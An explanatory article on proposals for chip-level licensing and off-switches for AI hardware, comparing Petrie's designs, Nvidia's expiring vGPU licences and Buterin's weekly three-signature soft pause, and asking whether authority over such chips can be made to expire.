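# Hardware- and cryptography-enforced expiry of authority over AI chips

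## What it means for control over AI chips to expire

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Companies install these chips in data centres, often tens of thousands at a time, to train and run AI models. Several researchers have proposed chips that work only while someone outside the data centre keeps sending signed permission. Whoever signs could slow or stop a large part of the world's AI, so it matters whether that power can have an end date and whether the people who hold it could postpone that date.

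The proposals target chips because the other ingredients of AI, such as datasets and algorithms, are easy to copy and therefore hard to control. Chips are physical objects, and O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, trace the manufacture of AI chips to a handful of firms, chiefly Nvidia for design, TSMC for fabrication and ASML for fabrication machines. As of 2023, high-end data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced, so rules for them could exclude the chips in phones and washing machines.

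In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) gives three engineering reasons for governing AI through chips: a large training run draws enough power for outsiders to notice it, a government can keep chips out of a buyer's hands, and the number of operations performed gives a rough measure of what a developer can build. This case is weakening somewhat, because developers need less computing each year to reach a given level of ability, and startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. O'Gara and colleagues expect scattered training to weaken licensing less than it weakens controls on how chips connect to each other, which makes sense because a chip that needs a licence needs it wherever it is.

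### How a chip recognises permission

A digital signature uses two linked numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute from a message a string of digits that only that key could have produced. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the string against the message. The check fails if even one character of the message has been changed, and there is no known practical way to work out the private key from the public one.

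Public-key signatures suit a chip that sits in someone else's building, because the chip needs only the public key. That key can check permissions but can't create them, so an owner who reads it out gains nothing. An owner who replaced it with their own public key could sign their own permissions, so the designs put the key in memory that nobody can rewrite.

The permission is a licence, a digitally signed message that lets a chip run for a limited time or amount of work. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the licence specifies how much computation it allows, which chip it is for, and its own serial number. The chip first checks the signature, so a forged licence fails. It then compares the chip number with its own, so that the owner can't use one licence on many chips, and rejects old serial numbers, so that the owner can't reuse an old licence. (Other designs prevent reuse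 with a nonce, a number used once, which the chip generates and the signer has to include in the reply.) A meter counts the work done, and when the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or slows until a new licence arrives. An export licence, by contrast, is a legal permit to ship goods abroad, and a chip could have either without the other.

Authority over a chip, meaning the power to grant or refuse licences or to change the rules the chip enforces, is therefore mostly control of a private key, though there may be more than one such key. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sketched a security module that would block a chip unless it had both a current licence and current firmware. Firmware is the low-level software that runs a chip, and its maker can replace it with a signed update. Where the firmware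 contains the licence check, an update could remove the check, loosen it, or install a different public key. So whoever can sign the firmware also has authority over the chip, whatever the official arrangement about licences, and can remove an end date that exists only in firmware.

### What expires, and what happens then

Authority expiry ends the power to issue, refuse or change permissions for chips to run. It differs from licence expiry, which ends a single permission while the authority that issued it keeps its power.

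Designers also have to choose what the chip does at the end of a term. It may stop (engineers say it "fails closed"), or the restriction may disappear and leave the chip running free (it "fails open"). Either outcome can go with either kind of expiry:

| | The chip stops | The chip runs free |
|---|---|---|
| **A licence expires** | A chip uses up its 30-day licence and shuts down until the owner gets another. | A signed order holds a chip at half speed for 30 days. Nobody signs a new order, and full speed returns. |
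| **The authority expires** | The signers destroy their private key. Chips that still need licences use up their last ones and never work again. | The chip's circuits skip the licence check after a date that the maker built in. |

A chip that "stops" may still run very slowly. One scheme that Ansari describes would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance. A day's work would then take more than three months, which would make the chip effectively useless for training a large model.

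The bottom row contains two very different ways for power to end. Destroying the key while chips still depend on it does finish off the signers' power, and it finishes off the hardware as well. Everyone who owns such chips, or relies on a service that runs on them, would have an excellent reason to demand that the signers keep the key a little longer. An end date that wrecks billions of dollars of equipment is an end date that people will work hard to postpone. (It could also happen by accident, if the only copy of the key were lost.)

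A chip that runs free on a fixed date creates no such pressure from its owners, because they only have to wait. But it needs a reliable way to track the date, since an owner who could set its clock forward past the expiry date would end the authority over the chip immediately. If a chip instead stops working at expiry, its owner has a reason to slow the clock. Both designs therefore need a clock or counter that the owner can't tamper with.

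### Why a short licence is not a sunset

A legal sunset is a clause that ends a law or an official power on a set date unless the legislature acts to renew it.

If a chip stops working when its licence expires, the signer of the licence can shut it off by doing nothing, which is the fullest use of the signer's power. With a seven-day licence, the chip is off within a week, and the signer doesn't have to issue an order, give a reason or win a vote. Such a licence can look like a very strict sunset clause, with a renewal every week instead of every few years, but it is closer to the reverse, because inaction under a sunset clause ends the power itself.

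Shorter licence terms give the signer more control. If a signer decides on a random day that a data centre should stop, the chips can keep running until their current licences expire. With yearly licences, that takes up to 365 days, and about six months on average. With weekly licences, it takes at most seven days, and three or four on average. Each renewal also lets the signer attach a condition, such as handing over training records or dropping a customer, so weekly licences provide 52 such opportunities a year instead of one. A one-minute term would work much like a live switch, while a ten-year term would be close to selling the chip outright, since the owner will probably have replaced it by then. O'Gara and colleagues leave the right size of a licence as an open question, noting that smaller allowances mean more frequent renewals, which have both drawbacks and benefits for governance.

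The owner is better off when it is the restriction that expires. If a signer must keep issuing orders to hold a chip at half speed, a short term places a burden on the signer, because the limit lifts when the orders stop. This is closer to a sunset but still isn't one, because the signer can keep renewing the orders indefinitely without anyone's approval. The authority itself ends only if the signature stops having any effect after a set date that the signer cannot change alone.

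### Several key holders

Requiring signatures from several parties is one way to keep any one of them from acting alone. In k-of-n signing, n parties each hold a key, and a message is valid only if at least k of them sign it. Renewing a licence therefore requires at least k key holders to sign.

If a renewal needs approval from k of the n holders, it fails when at least n − k + 1 of them refuse, because at most k − 1 are then left to approve it.

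In a 5-of-7 scheme, any five of the seven holders can renew the licence. Any three can make it lapse by refusing, because only four are then left to sign. In a 3-of-3 scheme, all three must sign, so any one of them can block renewal.

The number of holders needed to renew, k, and the number needed to block renewal always add up to n + 1. Raising k therefore makes renewal harder and blocking easier, and no setting makes both hard. With seven holders, a 4-of-7 rule requires four to renew and four to block. A 6-of-7 rule requires six to renew and two to block, and at 7-of-7 every holder has a veto.

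This interacts badly with short licences. Suppose each holder misses one weekly signature in a hundred, for any reason from a political quarrel to a power cut, and that they miss them independently. A 5-of-7 scheme would then get through a full year of weekly renewals without a gap about 99.8% of the time. A 3-of-3 scheme would manage it about 21% of the time. (Real holders would not be independent. Three allied governments might well refuse in the same week, and then the 5-of-7 figure is far too optimistic.)

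Whether a high signature threshold k protects chip owners depends on what happens at expiry. In a 5-of-7 scheme, any three key holders can block renewal. If the chips stop working at expiry, those three can shut them off, and raising k lets a smaller group do so. If the restriction lapses instead, the same three can end it, and raising k makes it harder to keep in place. The second arrangement is the useful one for an end date. If extending the authority past its date takes six of seven signatures, any two holders can let it end by refusing to sign.

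These calculations concern schemes that nobody has built for AI chips. Ansari found no prototype of shared cryptographic control over training runs. The unsolved problems Ansari lists include how to choose the holders and what should happen when one of them doesn't respond, which is again the question of whether the chips should stop or run without restriction.

### Where things stood in late 2026

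As of December 2026, no AI chip on sale appears to carry an operating licence whose keys a state holds. The closest equivalents are commercial. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, under which Intel holds the keys and customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip they already have.

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, states in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip) "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The statement compares such a control to a car dealer keeping a remote for the parking brake in case he decides you shouldn't be driving. A firm end date would partly address the objection about who controls the chip and for how long. It would do little about the security objection, that hackers could find a built-in way to disable a chip, because the weakness would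 be there for the whole term.

Companies and legislators have instead focused on the location of chips. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States (newer companies that rent out AI computing) to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of its products and already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The announcement describes a location check but no licence that a chip would need in order to run. The Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling, also focuses on location. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require mechanisms to verify whether exported chips have been diverted. In November Congress was still negotiating the Act as part of the annual defence bill. A separate proposal would let the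 Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful AI systems throttled or shut down, but it applies to models, not chips (James, 2026, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*).

The technology for licensing lags behind the proposals. Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy sorts 20 hardware mechanisms into four grades: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. It grades off-switches built into the chip, remote disablement and hardware-enforced licensing as "requires R&D", meaning that they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. It also rates remote disablement as politically "speculative", because many states would not accept a chip that another state can turn off. Multiparty control is "speculative" on technical grounds too. Neither of the two most detailed designs for metering and licensing on the chip had been fabricated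 or tested against physical attack.

These grades are one author's reading of the published literature, and secret work inside chip companies or governments could be further along. The time estimates have an even weaker basis. They start from a January 2024 CNAS estimate that development would take leading firms 18 months to four years. Ansari adds four years for enough of the world's chips to have the feature. On those figures, a serious effort that began in December 2026 would reach wide deployment between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari also estimates when chip manufacturing might have spread too widely for anyone to require such features, and gets 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones.

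CNAS suggested that firmware updates could put early versions of an operating licence on exported chips in the short term, without waiting for new hardware. An end date set by a firmware update would be the weak kind, which the next signed update can remove.

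## Chip licences that run out: offline licensing and embedded off-switches

In January 2024 CNAS and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, each published a report that proposed "offline licensing" for AI chips. "Offline" means that the chip needs no live connection to the regulator that issues its licences. Both reports covered many mechanisms and gave few details of this one. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, supplied the details that April, for the simplest version that might work. (James Petrie later co-wrote the report by O'Gara and colleagues, whose account of licensing mostly follows the April design.)

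New chips take years to design and make. To allow faster deployment, Petrie designed the licence check to run in firmware, which a chip maker could also send to chips it had already sold. He guessed that a proof of concept would take three months, a sturdier version six months, and deployment at least a year. No chip maker appears to have adopted the design.

### A licence check in firmware

The design needs three fairly common security features. The chip has to reject firmware that its maker hasn't signed. It needs rollback protection, which stops it from returning to older firmware that has no licence check. It also needs some memory that survives a power cut and that the owner can't easily rewrite. Nvidia mentions the first two in its product brief for the H100, one of its data-centre AI chips. Petrie infers that the H100 has the third, since rollback protection has to record a version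 number somewhere.

Each licence allows a set number of clock cycles, or ticks of the chip's internal clock. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which last just under six days at two billion cycles a second.

When the chip starts up, it looks in its memory for a licence. It checks that the licence has its own chip number, that the serial number is higher than any it has used, that the allowance is a sensible figure, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key. If everything passes, the chip records the serial number, adds the allowance to a meter and runs normally. The meter counts down, and at zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no further computing. Switching the chip off forfeits any remaining allowance.

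Clock cycles are a crude measure. They show roughly how long a chip has been in use, but not what it was doing. O'Gara and colleagues list alternatives that reveal more, such as the volume of data moving between chips, which would point to a large training run across many chips. But Petrie only wanted to turn chips on and off, which doesn't require that detail. Every AI chip can count cycles, and most probably have several clocks, so a mismatch between them could expose tampering.

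Memory limits how short a licence can be. The safest place to record a used licence is a set of tiny fuses that the chip can blow but never restore, and Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip has 100, uses one per licence and lasts five years, each licence has to cover about 18 days. If a regulator issued daily licences instead, the chip would run out of fuses in the fourth month. Petrie's alternative is for the chip to put a nonce in each request, so that it doesn't have to keep a record of old licences.

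The regulator's public key sits inside firmware that the chip maker signs, so the regulator has authority only as long as the maker cooperates. Yet Petrie argues that chip makers shouldn't decide who gets a licence, because a company that fears bad publicity may not want to refuse its customers.

An end date written into the firmware would be easy to postpone before it arrives and somewhat harder to reverse afterwards. While the chips still need licences, the regulator can force through an update that postpones the date by licensing only chips that have installed it. In Petrie's proposal, chips report their firmware version in a signed message, so the regulator could check. Once the date has passed and the chips run without licences, the regulator can no longer do this. Owners have no reason to install an update that brings licensing back, and rollback protection doesn't help, since it only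 blocks older versions. The regulator would have to use the means Petrie suggests for getting the check onto chips in the first place: a legal order, the warranty, or access to future chips. Anyone who wants to extend such an authority would therefore do well to act before it expires.

Later work has mostly adopted the idea without building it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends firmware that makes chips report regularly to a trusted authority and shut down if someone moves them to a forbidden place, but concedes that this would not be perfectly secure. In a little over a year, the purpose of licensing also widened from stopping smugglers to halting AI development altogether. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes licensing as a "pause button", which a national regulator or treaty body that sets computing quotas could use by declining to renew licences.

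*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) addresses the last step, what the chip does when permission is missing. Ma and Forzani simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre GPU, and cut back parts of its memory system one at a time. Cutting some parts to an eighth of normal lowered performance on typical language-model work by up to 80%. They were concerned with misbehaving AI models rather than unlicensed owners, but the same circuits could slow a chip by a chosen amount when its licence expires.

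### A GPU licence that already expires

Nvidia already sells virtual GPU software that uses expiring licences. The software lets several virtual machines (simulated computers running on one physical computer) share a GPU. According to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, each virtual machine must borrow a licence from a licence server when it starts. The loan lasts a day by default, and an administrator can set it anywhere from ten minutes to seven days.

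A machine that loses contact with the server can keep working until its borrowed licence expires. The software then warns the user, and the machine has to get a new licence. According to the guide, an unlicensed machine slows down in stages, timed from when it started. For the first 20 minutes it runs at full capability. After that the software caps graphics at 15 frames per second and slows any program that uses CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computing on its GPUs. After 24 hours the cap falls to three frames per second and CUDA stops working, which would halt almost any AI program. Full capability returns when the machine gets a licence, though some programs may need a restart.

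Daily renewal is workable in an ordinary data centre, at least when customers have agreed to it. The guide gives less reason to expect it to work on owners who haven't, because the enforcement is in driver software on the customer's own machines, and several kinds of installation have no enforcement except the contract. Nvidia can accept this because a business that depends on it for support is unlikely to cheat over a graphics licence, but a smuggler with 10,000 chips would not have that reason to comply.

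A machine needs a token file from the customer's Nvidia account to borrow licences. By default, the token lasts 12 years, more than 4,000 times as long as the licence it is used to borrow.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

A firmware check gives a physical attacker one thing to defeat. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, moves the check into the silicon and repeats it thousands of times. Each copy, called a security block, controls a small operation the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data left or right. To run the chip without licences, an owner would have to disable most of the blocks while leaving the circuits they control intact.

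Each block works independently:

1. The block generates a nonce of 128 random bits. The randomness comes from a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates whose timing jitters unpredictably.
2. The chip sends out the nonce, and the owner passes it to whoever issues licences.
3. The issuer signs a licence for that nonce and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key in its own wiring, and checks that the licence matches the nonce.
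5. If both are right, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
6. The allowance falls by one with every operation that the block lets through.
7. At zero, the block halts the circuit it controls.

Petrie calls this a deadman's switch, after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. The chip has to stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded building with no internet connection.

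The circuits are small. A compact signature checker needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie estimates that the whole block needs under 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would use up to 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The share of transistors is a fair stand-in for the share of chip area in a rough estimate. Fitting thousands of extra circuits into a crowded layout may be harder than finding the space.

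An old licence would work again if a block repeated an old nonce, but the chance of this is negligible. In a footnote, the paper estimates the number of past licences by multiplying 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips, two licences per block per day and five years of 365 days. It gives the result as 36 × 10¹², but the correct product is 3.65 × 10¹². (With 10,000 blocks per chip it would be 36.5 × 10¹², so perhaps one number changed between drafts and the other didn't.) There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible nonces, so the chance that a new one matches an old one is about 10⁻²⁶ using the corrected figure, or 10⁻²⁵ using the printed one. Using the corrected figure, an owner who could draw a billion new nonces every second for a century would have roughly one chance in 30 million of a match.

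The same factors imply more signatures than any committee could consider one by one, a consequence the paper doesn't discuss. Two billion licences a day is about 23,000 signatures a second, and ten times that with 10,000 blocks per chip. The key holders would approve a policy and leave the signing to machines, unless a revised design let one signature cover many blocks. Either way, an automatic system would in practice renew licences until someone told it to stop, instead of the regulator deciding on each renewal.

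### An allowance with no calendar

The allowance counts operations, not days, so a "daily" licence covers roughly the work a busy chip does in a day. A chip running at a tenth of its capacity could make it last ten days, and an idle chip uses none of it. A weekly licence therefore guarantees that a data centre stops within seven days only if its chips run at full capacity. The issuer controls how much more computing can happen but can only estimate when it will end.

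The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. This stops an owner from building up a reserve and storing the chips for later, but a data centre recovering from a blackout can't compute until the issuer has answered a fresh nonce from every block. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which leaves time to restore a broken connection, by satellite or by carrying storage devices if necessary. Longer licences don't help after a power failure, because the chips lose their remaining allowance.

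The block has no clock, so nobody can set its clock back. But this is a serious gap for an end date, because the design can't make the licensing requirement lapse on a given day. A limit would have to count something other than calendar time.

One of Petrie's variants keeps a count of licences used. Because it is hard to verify that a random number generator is random, some blocks could build each nonce from a fixed block number and this count. They would store the count in antifuses, links that a circuit can close once and never reopen. Daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 antifuses. Petrie doesn't specify what a block should do once it has used them all. If the block stops working, the chip has a maximum lifespan, and the issuer's power lasts as long as the chip does. If the block instead opened permanently, the issuer's power would end after a fixed number of licences,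 though not on a fixed date, and no signature could extend it.

### Keys that last as long as the chip

Each block checks licences with a public key that is built into the circuit pattern (mask ROM), so no one can change it after manufacture. Petrie chose this over writing the key into the finished chip because it leaves less room for mistakes or sabotage. It also means the chip maker can no longer change the key in an update, as it could in the 2024 design.

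The drawback is that nobody else can change it either. At two licences a day, each block would go through 3,650 licences in five years, all signed with the same key. Although each licence lasts only about half a day, the power to grant or refuse licences lasts until the chip wears out or its owner throws it away.

Suppose a legislature gives a regulator the licensing power for three years and then lets the law lapse. The chips still need signatures to keep running. If the regulator obeys the law and stops signing, every licensed chip halts within days. If it keeps signing to prevent that, it is using a power it no longer legally has. The legislature would probably, and understandably, renew the law to avoid both outcomes.

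A stolen key is a similar problem, since a thief could sign licences for as long as the chips last and no update would shut the thief out. Petrie proposes using different keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage, and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to sign a licence. The paper also recommends keeping several encrypted backups of the key in different places, because destroying the key would otherwise disable the chips for good. Those backups would make it harder for the issuer to prove, at the end of its term, that no copy survives.

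In one variant, the issuer's control does wear out with use, whatever anyone decides. Petrie suggests including some blocks that share a long secret with the issuer, 10,000 bits in the example, in case all the cryptography fails. Each licence reveals 50 of those bits. After about 100 licences, enough for five years at roughly one a month, an owner who kept every licence would know up to half the secret, and Petrie estimates that faking a licence would then take about a year of guessing. Another 100 licences could reveal the rest. However, Petrie includes these blocks as a backup to the other kinds, so the chip as a whole would stay locked.

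### Attacks and defences

Petrie designs mainly against a secret, non-state project that has about a billion dollars and real hardware expertise and is trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. A state that attacks the chips openly is a harder case. Petrie considers attackers who try to reuse licences, do useful work on parts of the chip that no block controls, disturb a check while it runs, physically alter the circuits, or read out secrets.

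Most of the defences rely on having many copies of the circuit. An attack that occasionally works against one copy would have to work against thousands, on every chip, without breaking anything. The main design also stores no secret on the chip that an attacker could read out. To guard against sabotage at the factory, Petrie recommends auditing the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to check that they match it.

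It is a strong argument, but only on paper until someone makes such a chip for an attacker to try.

### Can buyers trust the signature scheme?

The main version of the block checks licences with ECDSA, a widely used signature method based on elliptic curves. Its users have to agree on a curve, which is a set of public numbers. NIST, the US standards institute, published the best-known curves in 2000. They derive from starting numbers, or seeds, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without explanation. Some people suspected that the NSA had searched for seeds that would produce curves with a weakness only it knew about. On an AI chip, such a weakness could have let the agency forge licences.

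In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced that the company's AI, Claude, had worked out that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had organised a reward for the solution three years earlier, reproduced the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026).

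To rig the curve, the NSA would have needed many seeds to choose from. Even if it could have picked any second in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 usable seeds that second produced, it would have had only about a billion options, or 30 bits. Critics' most specific scenario needed 70 bits, about a trillion times as many options. Valsorda concludes that the new finding rules out that scenario and leaves too few options for any deliberate backdoor.

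Specialists already had few worries about the curves. The finding may matter more to a foreign government deciding whether to buy American chips that carry an American lock. It removes one reason to distrust the lock but doesn't change who controls it.

A large enough quantum computer could also work out an ECDSA private key from the public one. Valsorda notes that the NIST curves are about to give way to "post-quantum" signatures, which should withstand quantum computers. Most computers can switch to a new method through a software update, but a block with its method fixed in silicon can't.

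Choosing a post-quantum method now carries its own risk. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a new post-quantum signature scheme. No deployed system was affected, but a chip designer who had built HAWK into silicon the year before could not have removed it. Petrie proposes mixing blocks that use different methods on each chip, so that breaking one method unlocks only some of the blocks. If every method were broken, anyone could sign licences, and the key holder's authority would end at an unplanned time.

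### The case against any off-switch

Nvidia issued its statement against kill switches in August 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that it appeared in English and Chinese, the week after Chinese regulators summoned the company's executives over possible tracking features in its H20 chips. The regulators were acting on a suspicion, whereas the product description of a licensed chip would disclose the foreign control.

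NVIDIA cites as a precedent the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the NSA introduced in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the mere existence of the access put users off. The comparison only partly fits licensing, because Clipper let officials read private messages, whereas a licence check only decides whether a chip runs. But Petrie accepts that each chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, and that operators of disconnected data centres may worry about leaks. Their worry is reasonable, because an outside observer can't tell random numbers from encrypted secrets.

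NVIDIA also distinguishes a hardwired switch from optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature. This distinction is how the company can sell GPU licences that expire daily and still oppose kill switches. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) adds that makers can patch a flaw in software but not in hardware. That criticism applies especially to the embedded off-switch, which is hard to remove because it is permanent. The firmware version can be changed, which makes it easier both to repair and to defeat.

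Supporters of licensing reply that buyers may get something in return. Petrie suggests that a licence check could let chip makers sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. O'Gara and colleagues make a similar case but warn that governments might need extremely high confidence before relaxing any controls. Buyers who can't otherwise get the chips may well accept a lock, but most of Nvidia's customers can already get them without one and would gain nothing from it.

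The remaining objection, from both NVIDIA and Ma and Forzani, is that an off-switch is a single point of failure. Petrie's thousands of blocks protect against someone trying to unlock stolen chips, but not against someone trying to turn chips off. Every block stops if the signatures stop, so an enemy who wanted to halt a country's AI would attack the signing service instead. Petrie's defences against this are secure key storage, backups, licences long enough to outlast an interruption, and a quorum of signers. The quorum makes the key harder to steal, but a high one also makes it easier for a few signers to turn the chips off.

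## Weekly signatures from three international bodies: Buterin's soft pause

For a licensing system meant to catch smugglers, a few signers who can turn off every chip at once are a weakness. In January 2025 Vitalik Buterin proposed such a group on purpose. Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public record that thousands of computers keep together, adding entries in batches called blocks so that no single one of them can quietly change the past. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, wanted a way to halt most of the world's AI computing in an emergency without letting anyone choose who carries on. (The title stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", his programme of speeding up technologies that protect people and spread power around.)

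Buterin's proposal answers critics of an essay he had written a year earlier. They argued that if human-level AI was three years away and superintelligence another three, defences would take too long to build, so somebody also had to slow the dangerous work down. Buterin found this the most compelling objection to his programme. His milder answer was legal liability for the harm AI does. He would back a hardware pause only if convinced that liability was too weak, and would use it on warning signs that a nearly superintelligent AI was starting to risk catastrophic damage. The pause would aim to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one to two years. He thought a year of "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

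Buterin proposes that makers fit industrial AI hardware, but not consumer devices, with a trusted chip that lets the hardware run only if it receives three signatures each week. Three major international bodies, which he doesn't name, would each supply one, and at least one body would have no military ties. The scheme is 3-of-3, so the hardware would stop if any signature were missing when the week's authorization expired.

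The size of the cut would depend on how much of the world's hardware had the trusted chip. Suppose, ignoring consumer devices, that all new hardware has it from some date, that total computing power doubles every year, and that nobody scraps anything old. Hardware without the chip would fall to a tenth of the total after about 3.3 years and to a hundredth after 6.6. Even then, the signers couldn't achieve a 90% cut until more than three years after that date.

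### One notice for every chip

Buterin's signatures are device-independent, meaning that the signed message doesn't refer to a particular chip. In Petrie's embedded off-switch, by contrast, each licence is valid only for one circuit's nonce. Buterin's message is in effect a public notice that AI hardware may run in a given week. Every chip has the same three public keys, so every chip accepts the same notice. An owner can copy it from a website, another data centre or a memory stick, without requesting it from the signers or telling them that the chips exist.

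This is why the signers can't shut off one owner. They would have to keep the notice from that owner while everyone else had it, and a single sympathetic or careless customer could pass it on.

It would be easier to exempt a favourite during a pause. The signers could sign in secret and give the notice only to a friendly army, which would have no reason to share it. To prevent this, Buterin suggests that the chip also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, where anyone could copy them. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Modern versions can also be short and quick to check, which matters more here because a chip can't search a whole blockchain. The army, or a thief who had stolen all three keys, could then run its chips only by letting everyone else run theirs. Buterin says to include the proof "if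 desired", but without it the scheme is all-or-nothing only as long as the signers publish what they sign.

Military exemptions are one of Buterin's main worries, because he considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and expects governments to exempt their own from any safety law. If a pause relied on legal orders, governments could add exemptions one at a time. Hardware that depends on a single worldwide authorization leaves less room for them. He also contrasts the scheme with export controls, which assume that one side deserves trust and the other doesn't.

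With a shared notice, the three bodies would also produce only 156 signatures a year in total, compared with billions a day in Petrie's design. Officials could therefore hold a real meeting before each signature.

But the signers cannot act against a single offender. A smuggled chip runs as well as a legal one, and if one developer is reckless, the signers can only respond by stopping everyone. That should discourage them from using the power for petty reasons, though it may also make them hesitate when the danger is real.

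The equal treatment lasts only while every chip has the same keys. Petrie's idea of different keys for different batches would let the signers turn off one batch, such as all the chips sold to one country. A government could also order its own manufacturers to leave the trusted chip out of military hardware. Buterin proposes random inspections to guard against cheating.

### How a chip could know what week it is

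A chip can verify that a licence is new if the licence includes a nonce from that chip. A single notice for every chip can't include a nonce from each of them, so an owner could replay last week's notice unless the chip could check the date. Buterin doesn't explain how it would do this, and it may be the hardest part of the design.

Numbering the notices isn't enough to stop every chip during a pause. Suppose that each notice allows a chip to run for one week, and that a chip rejects any notice numbered no higher than the last one it used. No owner could then use a notice twice on the same chip. But the old notices are public, and a chip kept in storage since the scheme began has used none of them. If a pause started after two years, that chip could use the 104 old notices in order and run throughout a two-year pause.

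The chip could carry its own clock, with a battery that keeps it running when the power is off. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by roughly ten minutes a year, so it is easily accurate enough. Nobody outside the building can withhold the time from it, but the owner can tamper with it. To stretch one week's notice over two years, the owner would have to slow the clock to about a hundredth of its normal speed, and the chip might detect this by comparing the clock with its other clocks. It would be harder to detect an owner who let the battery die and then set the clock back. The manufacturer could also set the clock wrongly at the factory.

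Alternatively, the chip could send a nonce to a time service, which would return it with the date and a signature. The owner couldn't forge the reply or reuse an old one. But the service could keep a favoured owner's chips running through a pause by sending them an old date, or stop another owner's chips by refusing to answer them. This would restore the selective power that the shared notice was meant to remove, and effectively make the time service a fourth signer. Owners could hide their identity by sending requests through an intermediary, unless the service required them to identify themselves. A service that broadcast the date to everyone couldn't single anyone out, but owners could replay old broadcasts.

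Showing a chip a blockchain block proves that the current date is no earlier than the block's, since blocks carry dates and nobody can know a block's contents in advance. But a cheating owner can show the chip an old block to make the date seem earlier than it is. Buterin's proof of publication has the same limit, because it shows that the signatures appeared but not that they appeared this week.

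To fix this, the chip would produce a nonce and the owner would put it on the blockchain. A block that contains the nonce can't be older than the nonce. A data centre could compress the nonces from thousands of chips into one short entry, so the cost would be small. To falsify the date, someone would have to control much of the blockchain or build a counterfeit that could fool a chip that gets all its blockchain data from its owner. Most of the computers that add blocks would have to act together to exclude the entry and withhold the date.

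This fits Buterin's aims best of the three, but it ties the hardware to one blockchain's rules. In September 2022, Ethereum changed how its computers agree on new blocks, and a chip with the old rules fixed in its silicon would have rejected every block since.

### A pause that one signer can prolong

The proposal fails as a sunset because nothing ends the signers' role. Permission to run lapses every week, but each chip would need new signatures from them for as long as it lasted.

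The design doesn't limit a pause to its intended one to two years. A pause under a law with a sunset clause would end by default, but here the chips stay off until all three bodies sign again. Any one body can therefore start or prolong a pause by refusing to sign. If two of them decide after 18 months that the danger has passed, the third can keep the chips off for another decade.

The 3-of-3 rule makes sense if the main fear is runaway AI, because the other two bodies can't outvote a non-military body that wants to stop. But it is a poor rule if the fear is blackmail, because any signer could hold up the world's AI industry until it got something it wanted, even something unrelated to AI.

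An accident could also cause a pause, since one missed signature from any of the three bodies would stop every chip. The bodies could guard against this by always signing four weeks ahead, but a deliberate pause would then take about a month to begin, which is a long time in the kind of emergency Buterin has in mind.

Buterin also doesn't give a rule for replacing a signer. International bodies can close, as the League of Nations did in 1946. If the keys were permanent, a body that closed or lost its key would stop every chip for good. If the keys could be replaced, whoever could replace them would hold much of the real authority. If two of the bodies could together replace the third, they could remove a member that refused to sign, and 3-of-3 would in practice become 2-of-3. Requiring all three to agree would prevent that, but would also make it impossible to replace a body that had closed.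 Chip makers could change the keys through a firmware update, but then they would have the final say.

The shared notice gives the signers an unusually simple way to give up their power. Because it contains nothing from the chip, they can sign notices for future weeks in advance. Notices for the next 20 years would take 3,120 signatures, and once the three bodies had published them, no body could take them back. Petrie's signers couldn't do this, because the nonces they would have to sign don't exist yet. But giving up power this way would be voluntary and would need all three bodies, so the scheme doesn't set an end date for their power.

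Buterin calls the scheme a temporary stopgap, because something that takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years, and laptops are exempt. By then, the signers would have a good argument for extending the scheme to laptops. Buterin expects strong pressure against that because having to go online every week would be a nuisance. This seems optimistic, since most laptops are online every day.

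### The Pause Button report

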